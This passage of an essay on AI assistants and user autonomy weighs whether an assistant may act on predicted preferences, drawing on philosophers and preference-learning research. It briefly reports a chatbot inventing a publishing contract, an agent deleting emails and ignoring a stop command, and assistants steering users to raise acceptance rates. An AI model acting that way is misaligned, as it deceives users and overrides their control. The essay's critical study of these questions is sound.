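People may sometimes already have a preference when they face a major decision. *Big Decisions* describes how Phoebe Ellsworth listed the advantages and disadvantages of a post she was considering at another university. Halfway through, she found that the list was "not coming out right" and that she needed more pluses on the other side. She apparently knew which answer she wanted. The same essay quotes a poem that recommends tossing a coin, because while it is in the air you realise which result you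 are hoping for.

An assistant could not tell from Lena's records alone whether she has a preference she hasn't noticed or has none. The assistant could draft both an acceptance and a refusal and let her see which one she is reluctant to send. Her reluctance might show what she wants, or it might be ordinary nervousness about a big change.

### Helping a person work out what they want

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) studied how well AI agents can help people form preferences when shopping, a much simpler matter than a major decision. Someone buying hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects where they can walk safely. An agent will learn nothing by asking such a buyer what depth they want.

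Saracay and colleagues sort product features by what a buyer needs to form a preference about them. Most people can say how much they want to spend as soon as an agent asks. They may need to see examples before they know which neckline they like, and may need an explanation before choosing between two unfamiliar fabrics.

In a test of this idea, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features. Everyone needed help with at least one feature, but which ones varied from person to person. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

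The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark with 300 simulated shoppers based on real clothing, film and book customers. An agent talks to a shopper for up to five turns and then recommends five items. The agent succeeds only if the shopper picks the right item, based on the preferences formed by then.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had a complete list of preferences from the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to help shoppers form them. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% for any type of product. All five have since been overtaken by newer models. Their main weakness was in helping shoppers form preferences, not in searching. They asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features without being asked. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm things they had already made clear.

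Saracay and colleagues gave two of the models, GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b, access to each shopper's past purchases or ratings, and both did worse. GPT-4.1 mini's average success fell from 36% to 24%. It rose to 46% when the researchers instead showed shoppers complete descriptions of the example items in place of the model's own.

However, CoShop's shoppers construct their preferences only in a weak sense. Each starts with a target item, the last thing a real customer bought or rated highly, and the agent helps the shopper discover preferences that match it. Once formed, these preferences never change. The benchmark therefore deals with people who lack knowledge, not people whose values will depend on what they choose. Lena's assistant could fill gaps in her knowledge by explaining the pension terms or what the new team does, but there is no equivalent of a target item for the life she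 might lead.

### When suggestions change what the assistant measures

When the sweater shoppers stated a preference after seeing examples, the examples may have revealed an existing taste or created a new one. To find out, researchers would have to show different people different examples and see whether the answers varied with the examples. *AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark, includes simulated "triggered" preferences for niche options that a shopper would be unlikely to want unprompted.

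The distinction matters more for an assistant that keeps learning from its user. If Lena's assistant first showed her the flats, her browsing is misleading evidence that she wants to move. But after several weeks of looking at them, she might come to want to move, and the inference would then be correct. A record of the assistant's prompting would show where her wish came from, but the wish would still be real.

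An assistant could even seem to predict well by causing what it predicts. Suppose people like Lena have a 90% chance of being content a year later whether they go or stay. An assistant that steered them all towards staying would seem right nine times out of ten, and so would one that steered them all towards going.

Suppose users who stay accept 95% of an assistant's later suggestions, because their lives are predictable, while those who move accept 80%. If a company trained its assistant to get as many suggestions accepted as possible, the training would favour advice to stay. This could happen without anyone intending it, and it would be hard to notice because the users would be content.

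An assistant cannot explain a pension or describe a city without affecting what its user wants, so a ban on influence would not work. But it could ask Lena for her view before showing her anything, so that she could later compare it with her view afterwards. It could also describe life in both cities in equal detail, since showing her only attractive flats in the new one would be closer to advertising.

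Ji argues that AI systems can create an "illusion of opting", in which a person seems to make a major choice while losing some of the ability to make it. In Ji's main example, a security guard in Guangdong spent months discussing his poems with a chatbot. It praised them, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan advance, and told him where to meet an agent and sign the contract. The chatbot had invented the advance, the meeting and the contract. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to demand an explanation.

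That case shows how far a chatbot can raise someone's hopes, but ordinary rules against deception would cover it. Ji's other example is harder because it involves no lie. A student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree was supposed to lead to.

If Lena's assistant tells her that she is 80% likely to refuse, she may think the question is nearly settled when it is still open. She may then refuse because the figure sounds like a fact about her, and her refusal would seem to confirm it. Ji calls such outcomes drift or conversion. Ji treats conversion as coercion, whereas Ullmann-Margalit's converts feel compelled without anyone forcing them.

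Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets have always shaped what people hope for, but thinks AI is new in that it can turn a vague idea into a detailed plan before the person has had time to test it. This is plausible, but Ji does not measure whether an assistant does this more than an enthusiastic careers adviser would.

Ji proposes three requirements. "Existential honesty" means admitting what a prediction cannot settle, so Lena's assistant should tell her that its estimate doesn't cover how the move might change her. "Ecological rationality" means fitting advice to a person's circumstances, since a recommendation matters more to someone who has few other advisers and little money to recover from a mistake. "Counterfactual reparation" means keeping alternatives open and helping people return to them if the advice turns out badly. An assistant could record what it advised and why,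 but it could not make an employer hold a job open.

### Trying a decision before making it

Lena faces different lives that she can't yet compare. Even if she has no preference between them, she is not indifferent as she would be between identical sweets, so her assistant's choosing for her can't be defended as no worse than picking one of the sweets. Whether the choice should be hers even without a preference depends on who has authority over it.

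Ullmann-Margalit suggests taking some of these decisions in smaller steps. A person who is offered a professorship in a country she has never visited could first ask to teach there for a term, then perhaps spend a year there with her family before deciding. Lena's assistant could draft a request to start with a three-month trial. The employer might refuse, but if it agreed, Lena would learn things about the job and herself that no record of her past contains.

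People can also drift into a major decision through small steps. During the trial, Lena might give up her flat, make friends and get used to seeing her father once a month, until going back feels like the drastic option. To guard against this, her assistant could put a date for the real decision in her calendar before she leaves, with a note of what she expects to miss.

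## The view that the decision belongs to the person even if the prediction is right

Suppose Lena's assistant predicts, with no chance of error, that if she read the offer this evening she would think about it for an hour and refuse. It sends the refusal at noon. On the earlier figures, sending it is worth 100 and asking her first is worth 99, because answering takes her a little effort and can't change the result. The second view's case for asking depended on the chance of a mistake, so it no longer applies. On the fourth view, the assistant has still done something wrong, because Lena herself has not refused the job. Anyone who holds this view has to explain what she lost, since the employer would have had the same answer by the evening.

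Part of the explanation is that the email was false. The employer would take a refusal to mean that Lena had considered the offer and decided against it, but at noon she had not even read it. A note predicting that she would refuse would have been true, but it would not have been a refusal.

### Agreements nobody made

In *The Original Position*, Dworkin (1973) argues that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He was replying to the philosopher John Rawls, who had defended two principles of justice by arguing that people who did not know their own talents and tastes would agree to them. In one of Dworkin's examples, poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but another is about to win and refuses. The first player can say that everyone would have agreed before the game to abandon a hand in that situation. But that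 only draws attention to how fair and sensible the rule is, and the imagined agreement adds no further reason to follow it.

A real agreement, unlike a predicted one, can bind people who misjudged their own interests when they made it. If Lena refuses the job and regrets it the next day, the employer can fairly hold her to her answer. But if her assistant refused without her permission and she objects, the fact that she would have refused anyway doesn't answer her objection.

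Dworkin also imagines someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. A court could not fairly make that person sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, Lena's two earlier refusals show at most what she would have said while her father was ill.

The reason someone would have agreed also matters. A player might have accepted a bad rule just to avoid missing the game, and can now be glad that nobody proposed it. Similarly, an assistant might correctly predict that a tired user would click "approve", but that gives little reason to think the user would be content with the action.

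The perfect predictor avoids these problems because it knows what Lena would decide today and why. Dworkin also makes a concession that supports relying on it, in his example of a doctor who gives blood to an unconscious man. The man later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor for the transfusion. Dworkin thinks it important that the man would have consented at the time, and says he "has lost nothing by not being consulted". Nobody could have consulted the man, whereas Lena can be reached by phone. But that difference matters only if being asked is worth something to her apart from the result, and Dworkin's argument about contracts does not show that it is.

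### Reasons to want a choice

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon tried to say what that value might be in *The Significance of Choice* (1988), which begins with a restaurant menu. A diner who orders for herself will usually get food she likes, so the choice has instrumental value. That value depends on the circumstances, because if she doesn't know the cuisine, she may eat better when a friend orders. If Lena's assistant predicts perfectly, she has no instrumental reason to answer the job offer herself.

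Other reasons for wanting to choose remain even if the prediction is right. A husband may want to choose his wife's anniversary present even though she would choose a better one, because the gift then reflects his feelings and his attention to what she likes. Scanlon feels the same way about furnishing an apartment, and more strongly about what career to follow and where to work. Choice can also have symbolic value, because someone who is not allowed to decide what people normally decide for themselves may feel that others consider her incompetent. Scanlon developed the account further in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), and *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) gives the example of teenagers humiliated by mothers who insist on choosing their clothes.

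If Lena turned down the job to stay near her father, her staying would express something about their relationship. It could not express the same thing if software turned the job down without asking her, even if the software correctly predicted that she would have done so for that reason.

Not everyone would feel it as a loss, however. Scanlon mentions the mother in *Sophie's Choice*, who must pick which of her children will live. It would have been better for her if the guard had picked, because nobody could then have taken the result as a sign that she loved one child more. Lena might similarly prefer not to choose between her father and her career. She would then have a reason to let someone else choose, but the decision to do so would have to be hers.

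The symbolic reason is weaker in Lena's case. Nobody thinks an executive is incompetent because a secretary declines invitations for them. Walker (2020) argues in *Value of choice*, a paper about medical patients, that whether it is demeaning to deny someone a choice depends heavily on context, including whether other people get that choice. If every assistant answered job offers without asking, Lena would have little reason to take it as a judgment about her. But elderly users would have good reason to feel insulted if assistants consulted most other users and skipped them.

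Walker also argues that the opportunity to choose is what matters for this purpose. A patient may want the chance to choose between two very similar antibiotics and then leave the choice to the doctor. An assistant could therefore satisfy the symbolic reason just by asking Lena whether she wants to deal with the offer herself.

A supporter of prediction could reply that a perfect predictor would also know how much Lena cares about choosing, and could skip the question for users who don't care. This is a good reply to Scanlon, whose account rests on people's reasons for wanting a choice. Scanlon notes that moral arguments usually rely on a rough standard value for each kind of choice, because nobody knows its exact value to each person. Real assistants don't know it either, so a general rule that people answer their own job offers makes sense even if a few would rather not.

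### Making up one's mind

The philosopher Richard Moran's work suggests that something else would be missing, whether or not Lena cares about it. *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran, 2004), a summary of his 2001 book, distinguishes two kinds of question about one's own mind. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering something already there, and a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding. When Lena asks herself whether to take the job, she thinks about the work, the city and her father. If she looked up how often she had refused such jobs and stopped there, she would be treating herself as a stranger whose behaviour she had to guess.

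Moran connects deciding with responsibility. Someone who makes up her mind can say what she thinks without studying the evidence about herself, and she is answerable for what she thinks. Suppose the employer asks why Lena refused. The assistant could mention her two earlier refusals, which are evidence that she would refuse but aren't reasons against the job. It might correctly predict the reasons she would give, but at noon she has not yet acted on any of them.

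Hieronymi (2026) makes the point with a thought experiment in *Prediction and Decision*. Neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her that they will make her go for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, so she predicts that she will walk. But to walk intentionally, she still has to decide to, and she will decide because of what seems good about a walk, not because of the evidence about the chip.

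On Hieronymi's view, a forecast need not turn Lena into a spectator of her own life, so the assistant doesn't have to hide it for that reason. Hieronymi criticises philosophers who assign prediction and decision to separate points of view. A woman may fully trust her best friend's prediction that she will adopt a child and still have the decision to make. As she comes to see the reasons for adopting, she may just think that her friend knows her well. A person can also use a prediction as a reason, for instance by deciding to become a whistle-blower partly because she is confident her resolve will hold.

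Lena's refusal might be certain, but only because she will decide to refuse, so she still has to think about the offer. It would be fatalistic to treat her refusal like a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming terminal whatever the patient does. The patient should plan around that risk, even though the outcome is uncertain, because she can't change it. An assistant could tell Lena its forecast without taking the decision from her, but it would be safer to wait until she had thought about the offer, since some people would take the forecast as a reason to stop thinking.

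Moran and Hieronymi explain why a forecast is not a decision, but not why any particular decision is worth making. When an assistant books an aisle seat unasked, Lena has not decided on that either, and she may be glad of it. Their distinction applies equally to the seat and the job, so the fourth view needs something like Scanlon's reasons to explain why the job matters more.

### When predicted consent can matter

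Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives the best defence of taking predicted consent seriously. An unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, which normally requires consent. She would surely have agreed, and that seems to help make the transfusion permissible. Enoch considers two objections. One is Dworkin's, that consent is a power and does nothing until someone uses it. A thirsty person gets no relief from water that would have been there in other circumstances. The other objection is that the imagined consent does no work:

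1. The doctor may give the blood because the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of certain reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the doctor may give the blood because of her reasons, and her hypothetical consent adds nothing.

Enoch replies that the last step goes too far. The patient might have agreed because she feared death, felt a duty to her family, or wanted to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor need not know which. In each case she would have agreed, and that may be what makes the transfusion permissible. Explanations in science can work the same way. If a biological process needs a substance that dissolves in water, the substance's solubility may explain more than its exact physical structure, because other soluble substances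 would have worked too.

Enoch answers Dworkin's objection by asking why real consent matters. He compares two more unconscious patients, a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids transfusions and a man who is terrified of needles. Both would have refused, but giving blood to the Christian Scientist seems much more troubling. She endorses her wish to refuse and sees her faith as part of who she is, while the man may regard his fear as something to overcome. Giving her blood would attack something central to her, even though she is unconscious.

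Enoch concludes that autonomy involves two separate concerns. Nonalienation is the concern that a person's life should fit her deep commitments, and sovereignty is the concern that certain decisions are hers to make. Suppose a daughter refuses to pass her father the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but once he insists, he should have the last say. Predicted consent can sometimes satisfy nonalienation by helping others treat a person as her commitments require, but it cannot satisfy sovereignty.

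The salt example does not quite fit Lena, because the daughter resists a decision her father has made, and Lena has not made one. In a closer example from Enoch, a dictatorship might govern in a way that suited the deep commitments of everyone under it, but it would still be a dictatorship, because they would have no say. Similarly, an assistant that always guessed correctly and never asked would run Lena's life without giving her a say. One email is a far smaller matter than a government, but the assistant could match Lena's values there too and still leave her out of the decision.

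### What this would let an assistant do

Enoch's argument clearly applies to AI assistants, though Enoch does not write about them. Suppose Lena is a vegetarian on principle, and a conference needs her meal order while she is on a long flight. The assistant should order the vegetarian meal, because nobody can ask her and the order fits a commitment she endorses.

If Lena is at her desk, the assistant should ask her about a job offer. If she is on a flight and the offer will lapse before she lands, the assistant has no reason to refuse it, because silence would have the same result. It could tell the employer that she is travelling and ask for two more days. If the employer refused, and she had wanted this exact job for years, there would be some case for accepting provisionally, as long as she could withdraw without harm. The unconscious patient's doctor must either give the blood or let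 the patient die, but Lena's assistant can usually take a step that lets her decide later.

Nonalienation also requires more than an accurate prediction of choices. Suppose the assistant is certain that Lena would refuse. She would do so because new places make her anxious, and she wishes they didn't. The refusal would fit her past behaviour but not her deep commitments. To recognise this, the assistant would have to know which of her desires she endorses, and bookings and calendar entries contain little evidence of that.

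Even complete knowledge might not settle what to do. Enoch considers a man deeply committed to Christian Science who, if he were conscious, would give in to his fear of death and ask for a blood transfusion. Enoch thinks that both the man's commitments, which weigh against the transfusion, and his predicted consent to it count, but he is unsure what to do.

Enoch discusses an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. An assistant that predicts only whether Lena would say yes can miss this kind of objection. Christiano's approval-directed agent could do better, since it could predict that she would want to be asked.

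If Lena really would not mind, there may be little wrong with acting in a small matter. Enoch gives the example, which he credits to Tom Dougherty, of gently waking a train passenger at the last stop. In a later article, Enoch holds that a person's life is more autonomous the more control she has over its major decisions. This helps to explain why Lena's permission matters more for the job than for an aisle seat.

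### Permission given in advance

Lena can also decide before an offer arrives. Suppose that two years ago she had told her assistant to turn down any job in another city while her father was ill. Unlike a forecast, that instruction would have been her own decision, and it would count even if it turned out to be a mistake. She could also explain it if an employer asked. Because it stated her reason, it would have ended when her father recovered, whereas a forecast based on the resulting refusals might have stayed the same for years.

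A power of attorney, a document that authorises one person to act in another's name, shows the same difference between predicting someone's choices and being entitled to make them. A solicitor who barely knows Lena can sign her lease if she has given him that power, but her sister cannot sign it without the same authority, even if she can predict every choice Lena makes.

The permission-predicting model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* is right 85.1% of the time overall, and it relies partly on the finding that people's decisions resemble those of others. If a company applied such a model without telling its users, they would not have given permission even in the cases where it was right. A user who turned on the same model knowing how it worked would have authorised the agent to follow its predictions, including the roughly one in seven that are wrong.

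An assistant can exceed its permission even when it does something its user likes. Yan writes that "user preference is not task authorization". *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep the limits in place when the agent changes its plan. If Lena tells her assistant to deal with recruiters, it can turn away cold calls, but it should not assume that the instruction covers a firm offer from an employer who had interviewed her.

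Sometimes a warning and a chance to object are enough. Scanlon imagines a gym that is closing and tells its members that anything left in the lockers after 1 April will go to charity. A member means to collect his racquet but forgets. The owners may give it away, although he never decided to part with it, because he had a fair chance to keep it. Similarly, an assistant could tell Lena it will cancel an unused subscription on Friday unless she objects. But Scanlon thinks that when the stakes are very high, as in marriage or giving away a lot of property, only an explicit, conscious decision may protect people well enough. A job offer seems similar enough to require such a decision, since Lena could easily miss a message in a busy week.

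Lena must also be able to change her mind. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if a user withdraws consent halfway through a task, another agent may carry on regardless. Withdrawing consent also can't undo some effects. For example, an agent booking a table may already have given the user's address to a restaurant that had no table. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. If an assistant waited a day before sending a refusal, and told Lena it was waiting, she would have time to withdraw her permission.

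The hardest case is an instruction like "do whatever you think I'd want". Lena has given permission, but what she has permitted now depends on the assistant's prediction of what she wants. Walker discusses a patient who asks his adult daughter to choose his treatment, and she decides to forgo active treatment. Walker has no objection to this on grounds of symbolic value, because the patient had the opportunity to choose. It is less clear that the patient governed his own life, especially if he did not understand the risks when he handed over the choice.

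Lena's instruction might be enough for buying groceries but not enough to make the refusal of a job her decision. Scanlon jokes about a person who clicks "Agree" to install an update and then wonders whether the small print gave half his income to Bill Gates. Such a term probably would not bind him morally, since he could not reasonably have been expected to know about it. Likewise, if Lena could not have expected the instruction to cover jobs, she did not authorise the refusal. If she did expect it to, she made the decision to delegate, but her control over what follows still depends on learning what the assistant does in time to stop it.

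A broad delegation can also reduce her later choices without her noticing. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) calls this the "autonomy trap", in which a person consents to the use of her data and predictions based on it later limit her options in an unrelated part of life. If Lena's assistant hides every job it expects her to refuse, she won't know what she is missing and will have no reason to withdraw the permission. A monthly list of the hidden jobs would help, though some would no longer be open by then.

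### Standards for the role of an assistant

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with people's values. For a system with one user, researchers often take this to mean satisfying the user's preferences as fully as possible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, partly because they change. Preferences drift, and they also change as people learn, reflect, get used to what is available to them, and sometimes deliberately take up a new way of life.

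A designer could instead aim at what users would prefer if they knew more. This helps when users lack information, but not when two sets of preferences are equally well informed, as Lena's might be before and after a move. If the system served only her present preferences, it might steer how they changed. Some preferences come from oppressive or addictive surroundings, and others are wishes to harm people. In all these cases the designer needs a further standard for deciding which preferences should count.

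Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, with preferences serving as evidence about those standards. They argue that one common training method already works this way. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they favour. These people usually judge how helpful, truthful or harmless an answer is, rather than whether they would enjoy it themselves, so their "preferences" are evidence about what makes a good answer.

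Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest holding a general assistant to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would not assume it knows for certain what a person wants, or carry a preference over from one context to another without good grounds. When options are hard to compare, it would help the person make an informed choice without taking a position on which is best. It would respect the person's values, let them change, and refuse to harm others. By this standard, the assistant should not send Lena's refusal at noon even if it is sure of her answer, because the choice of job is hers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference matching for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality.

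Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to agree on the standards. In Lena's case that would include employers, who need to know whether an email in her name really comes from her. Where people have not agreed, they suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Dworkin's objection applies here, because Lena has not accepted a rule just because she would have. They have a partial answer, since they also want standards that AI developers can justify to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. The argument then depends on whether the standards are fair, as Dworkin thought it should.

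### The worry about paternalism

People who dislike paternalism, meaning interference with someone's choices for her own good, have reason to distrust this proposal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. Suppose Lena reads the job offer and tells her assistant to refuse it. The assistant has read three years of messages in which she wished for more demanding work, so it concludes that she is only nervous and doesn't send the refusal. It may be right about her values, but it is overruling a decision she has made, which is worse than acting before she has made one.

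The critics can add that the companies that sell the assistants currently write most of the standards. A public vote might be fairer, but it would favour the majority's idea of a sensible life, and people with unusual commitments, like the Christian Scientist, would meet the most resistance. Scanlon observes that people resent paternalistic laws when they value different things from the majority and don't think they are choosing badly.

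Scanlon also lists conditions under which limiting people's choices for their own good is likely to seem justified. The choice must be likely to cause a very serious loss, and the circumstances must make people poor at protecting themselves from it. They must lose little by being unable to express themselves through the choice. The tendency to choose badly must be widespread, so that the rule does not treat one group as inferior. Holding back Lena's refusal fails this test, because her choice of where to work shows a lot about what she cares about, and there is no sign that people in general can't judge job offers. Walker objects in similar terms to doctors who offer patients a choice but act on it only if they approve of the answer.

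Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that their ideal includes respect for autonomy, and that their example of resisting a user involves someone who wants to harm another person out of anger. They don't suggest overruling people about their careers. But they don't rank their standards, so a company could give more weight to its own reading of a user's values than they intended.

Much of the worry disappears if the standards limit only what an assistant does unasked, not what its user may tell it to do with her own life. If the assistant must ask Lena before answering a job offer, the decision is still hers. Even this rule would be paternalistic if she couldn't switch it off, since she may have good reasons to turn down every offer for a year without hearing about each one. She should be able to waive it by saying explicitly that she means job offers, and to change her mind later. When she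 tells the assistant to refuse, it could mention once that her father has recovered since she last turned down a job, but it should then send the refusal. Some people would find that reminder as irritating as a car's seat-belt buzzer, a nuisance that Scanlon considers trivial.

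## Whether behaviour can settle what someone prefers

If an assistant holds back Lena's refusal because she seems nervous, it has used her past behaviour to decide what she really wants. According to the first of the four views, such inferences can be good enough to act on. According to the second, the assistant should check them with her, and according to the third, she may not yet have a preference to infer. The disagreement is partly mathematical, because researchers have proved some results about what an observer can learn from behaviour alone.

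### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a computer looks for the behaviour that has the highest total score. Inverse reinforcement learning, which assistance games build on, starts with a record of behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense. For example, if a man walks past two cafés every morning to reach a third, a reward function that scores the third café highest would explain his route.

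Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and observed that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything. Someone who cares about nothing can't do better by acting differently, so this function fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. That rule excludes the zero function, but it is chosen for convenience. Applied to Lena's two refusals, it would favour a strong attachment to her city over a mild one, although both fit her behaviour.

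Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every score leaves a person's preferences unchanged. Varied evidence can remove more of it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that an observer can recover someone's reward function up to a constant, provided the observer sees them pursue the same goals in sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience. The proof relies on the observer already knowing how people turn their goals into choices, including the kind of randomness involved.

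### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the person's way of turning goals into actions, including all her biases and bad habits. Together they produce a policy π, a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

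p(R) = π

The observer wants to know a person's preferences, R, but sees only their behaviour, π. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 cannot work out the first number, which could be 3 or −3.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as they can by supposing that it already knows π and can predict everything the person does. Even then, very different pairs fit. Here are four for Lena:

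| Her goals | How she pursues them |
|---|---|
| Every action scores 0 | She does what she does regardless of the scores |
| Whatever she does scores 1, and anything else scores 0 | She always picks the highest score |
| Whatever she does scores −1, and anything else scores 0 | She always picks the lowest score |
| The exact opposite of her real goals | She treats every goal as she would really treat its opposite |

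Lena makes no mistakes in the second row and only mistakes in the third. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that any goals can be paired with some planner that would produce her behaviour. An assistant could therefore predict her behaviour perfectly without knowing anything about what she wants.

These pairs look absurd, and the natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and reason as follows:

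1. Applying the planner to the goals is a short step that turns any fitting pair into Lena's policy. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the first three pairs in the table.
3. So those three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
4. A realistic account also has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates, so it is probably longer.

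Simplicity can't exclude the fourth pair either, because reversing the signs of the true goals and planner adds almost nothing to the program.

The first three steps hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the true account took a single character, but only if they already knew that account. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the fourth step without proving it. Their evidence includes an experiment in which irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include many such details.

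To infer Lena's preferences from her behaviour, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Lena may still have preferences, and other people may still be able to learn them.

### Three explanations of Lena's refusals

Nobody would seriously suggest that Lena always tries to do the worst thing. But at least three explanations survive ordinary assumptions about people:

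| Explanation | What she wants | How she pursues it | The new offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loves her city | To stay | Effectively | She refuses and is glad |
| She keeps putting off leaving | To leave | By waiting for a better moment | She refuses and regrets it |
| She stayed for her father | To be near him while he was ill | Effectively | She probably accepts |

All three explanations fit her two past refusals. On the figures used earlier, there is a 25% chance that she stayed for her father, and if she did, a 20% chance that she will refuse the new offer. The other two explanations now share the remaining 75%, and under either one she is certain to refuse. However the assistant divides that 75% between them, its estimate of the chance that she will refuse remains 80%.

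The division still matters a great deal to Lena. Suppose sending a refusal is worth 100 if she wants to stay and −300 if she wants to leave. If q is the probability that she is putting it off, the expected value of sending the refusal is

(0.75 − q) × 100 − q × 300 + 0.25 × (0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 300) = 20 − 400q

The result is 20, as before, if there is no chance of procrastination, zero if the chance is 5%, and −130 if the first two explanations are equally likely. We could not tell which figure was right from the accuracy of the assistant's predictions.

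A supporter of the first view could reply that the assistant only has to do what Lena would do, which is refuse. But then the assistant may be procrastinating for her, and doing it more efficiently than she could. Anyone who says instead that she really wants to leave has to decide that her long-standing wish counts for more than her repeated choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about correcting for biases in the feedback people give to AI systems, warns of paternalism here and asks what it means to recover someone's "true" preference when they neither expressed it nor chose it.

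### Impatient and misinformed people

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) try to infer people's goals and weaknesses together. One weakness is hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d days away counts for, say, 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts like this would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100. Similarly, Lena might always be willing to move next year but never willing to move next month.

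In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a value of −1, exercising −16, and having exercised 30. She counts the immediate step in full, the next at half its value and the one after at a third. Before she joins, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer generally can't learn enough from the behaviour of people who discount this way to identify the best policy for them, even with unlimited data. It is also unclear what "best" means, since she would choose exercising before she joins and going home afterwards.

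In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Both routes are hard to explain if the observer assumes that people choose sensibly apart from random slips. A model that allows for temptation can infer that both women wanted to eat at the café and that only Beth foresaw the temptation. This inference isn't certain, because Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

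The researchers also showed 50 people a series in which someone ate doughnuts twice and ate at the vegetarian café once. Their model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the human judges agreed. Evans and colleagues take the match as support for the model. But the judges were almost evenly split, even though the world was very simple and contained three kinds of restaurant. It is a strength of the model that it allows for several explanations. A cruder model would have inferred a preference for doughnuts because the person chose them most often.

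### Why engagement can mislead a well-meaning platform

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. Online platforms can make the same mistake. The platform in their model tries only to make its users happy, regardless of profit, but it can observe only how long they stay.

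Each user has an impulsive side, which carries on whenever an item is tempting, and a thoughtful side, which decides the rest of the time. An item is worth v on average to the thoughtful side while it remains interested, and the user could spend the same time on something else worth W. After each item, the thoughtful side stays interested with probability q. Each item tempts the impulsive side with probability p. For someone who uses the platform, the averages per visit are:

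Items watched: 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit: (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time when the user benefits from the visit. The second covers the time when she has had enough but can't stop. The table shows the results for v = 3 and W = 1.

| | q | p | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Videos that hold her interest longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
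| More tempting videos | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |

Both changes double the viewing, so the platform sees the same increase, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other halves it. If the platform goes on making the videos more tempting, viewing rises to six items and the user gains nothing from her visits. If the videos become any more tempting than that, she gives up the platform altogether. The company would be puzzled, because until then it had seen only rising figures.

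An assistant that treats frequent use as a sign of satisfaction could misjudge what a user wants. If Lena scrolls through flats in another city every night, she may want to move, or she may just find it hard to stop looking at floor plans. Kleinberg and colleagues count the preferences of a person's thoughtful side as the real ones. That is reasonable, but it is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, and records of what someone viewed couldn't establish it.

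### How wrong the model of a person can be

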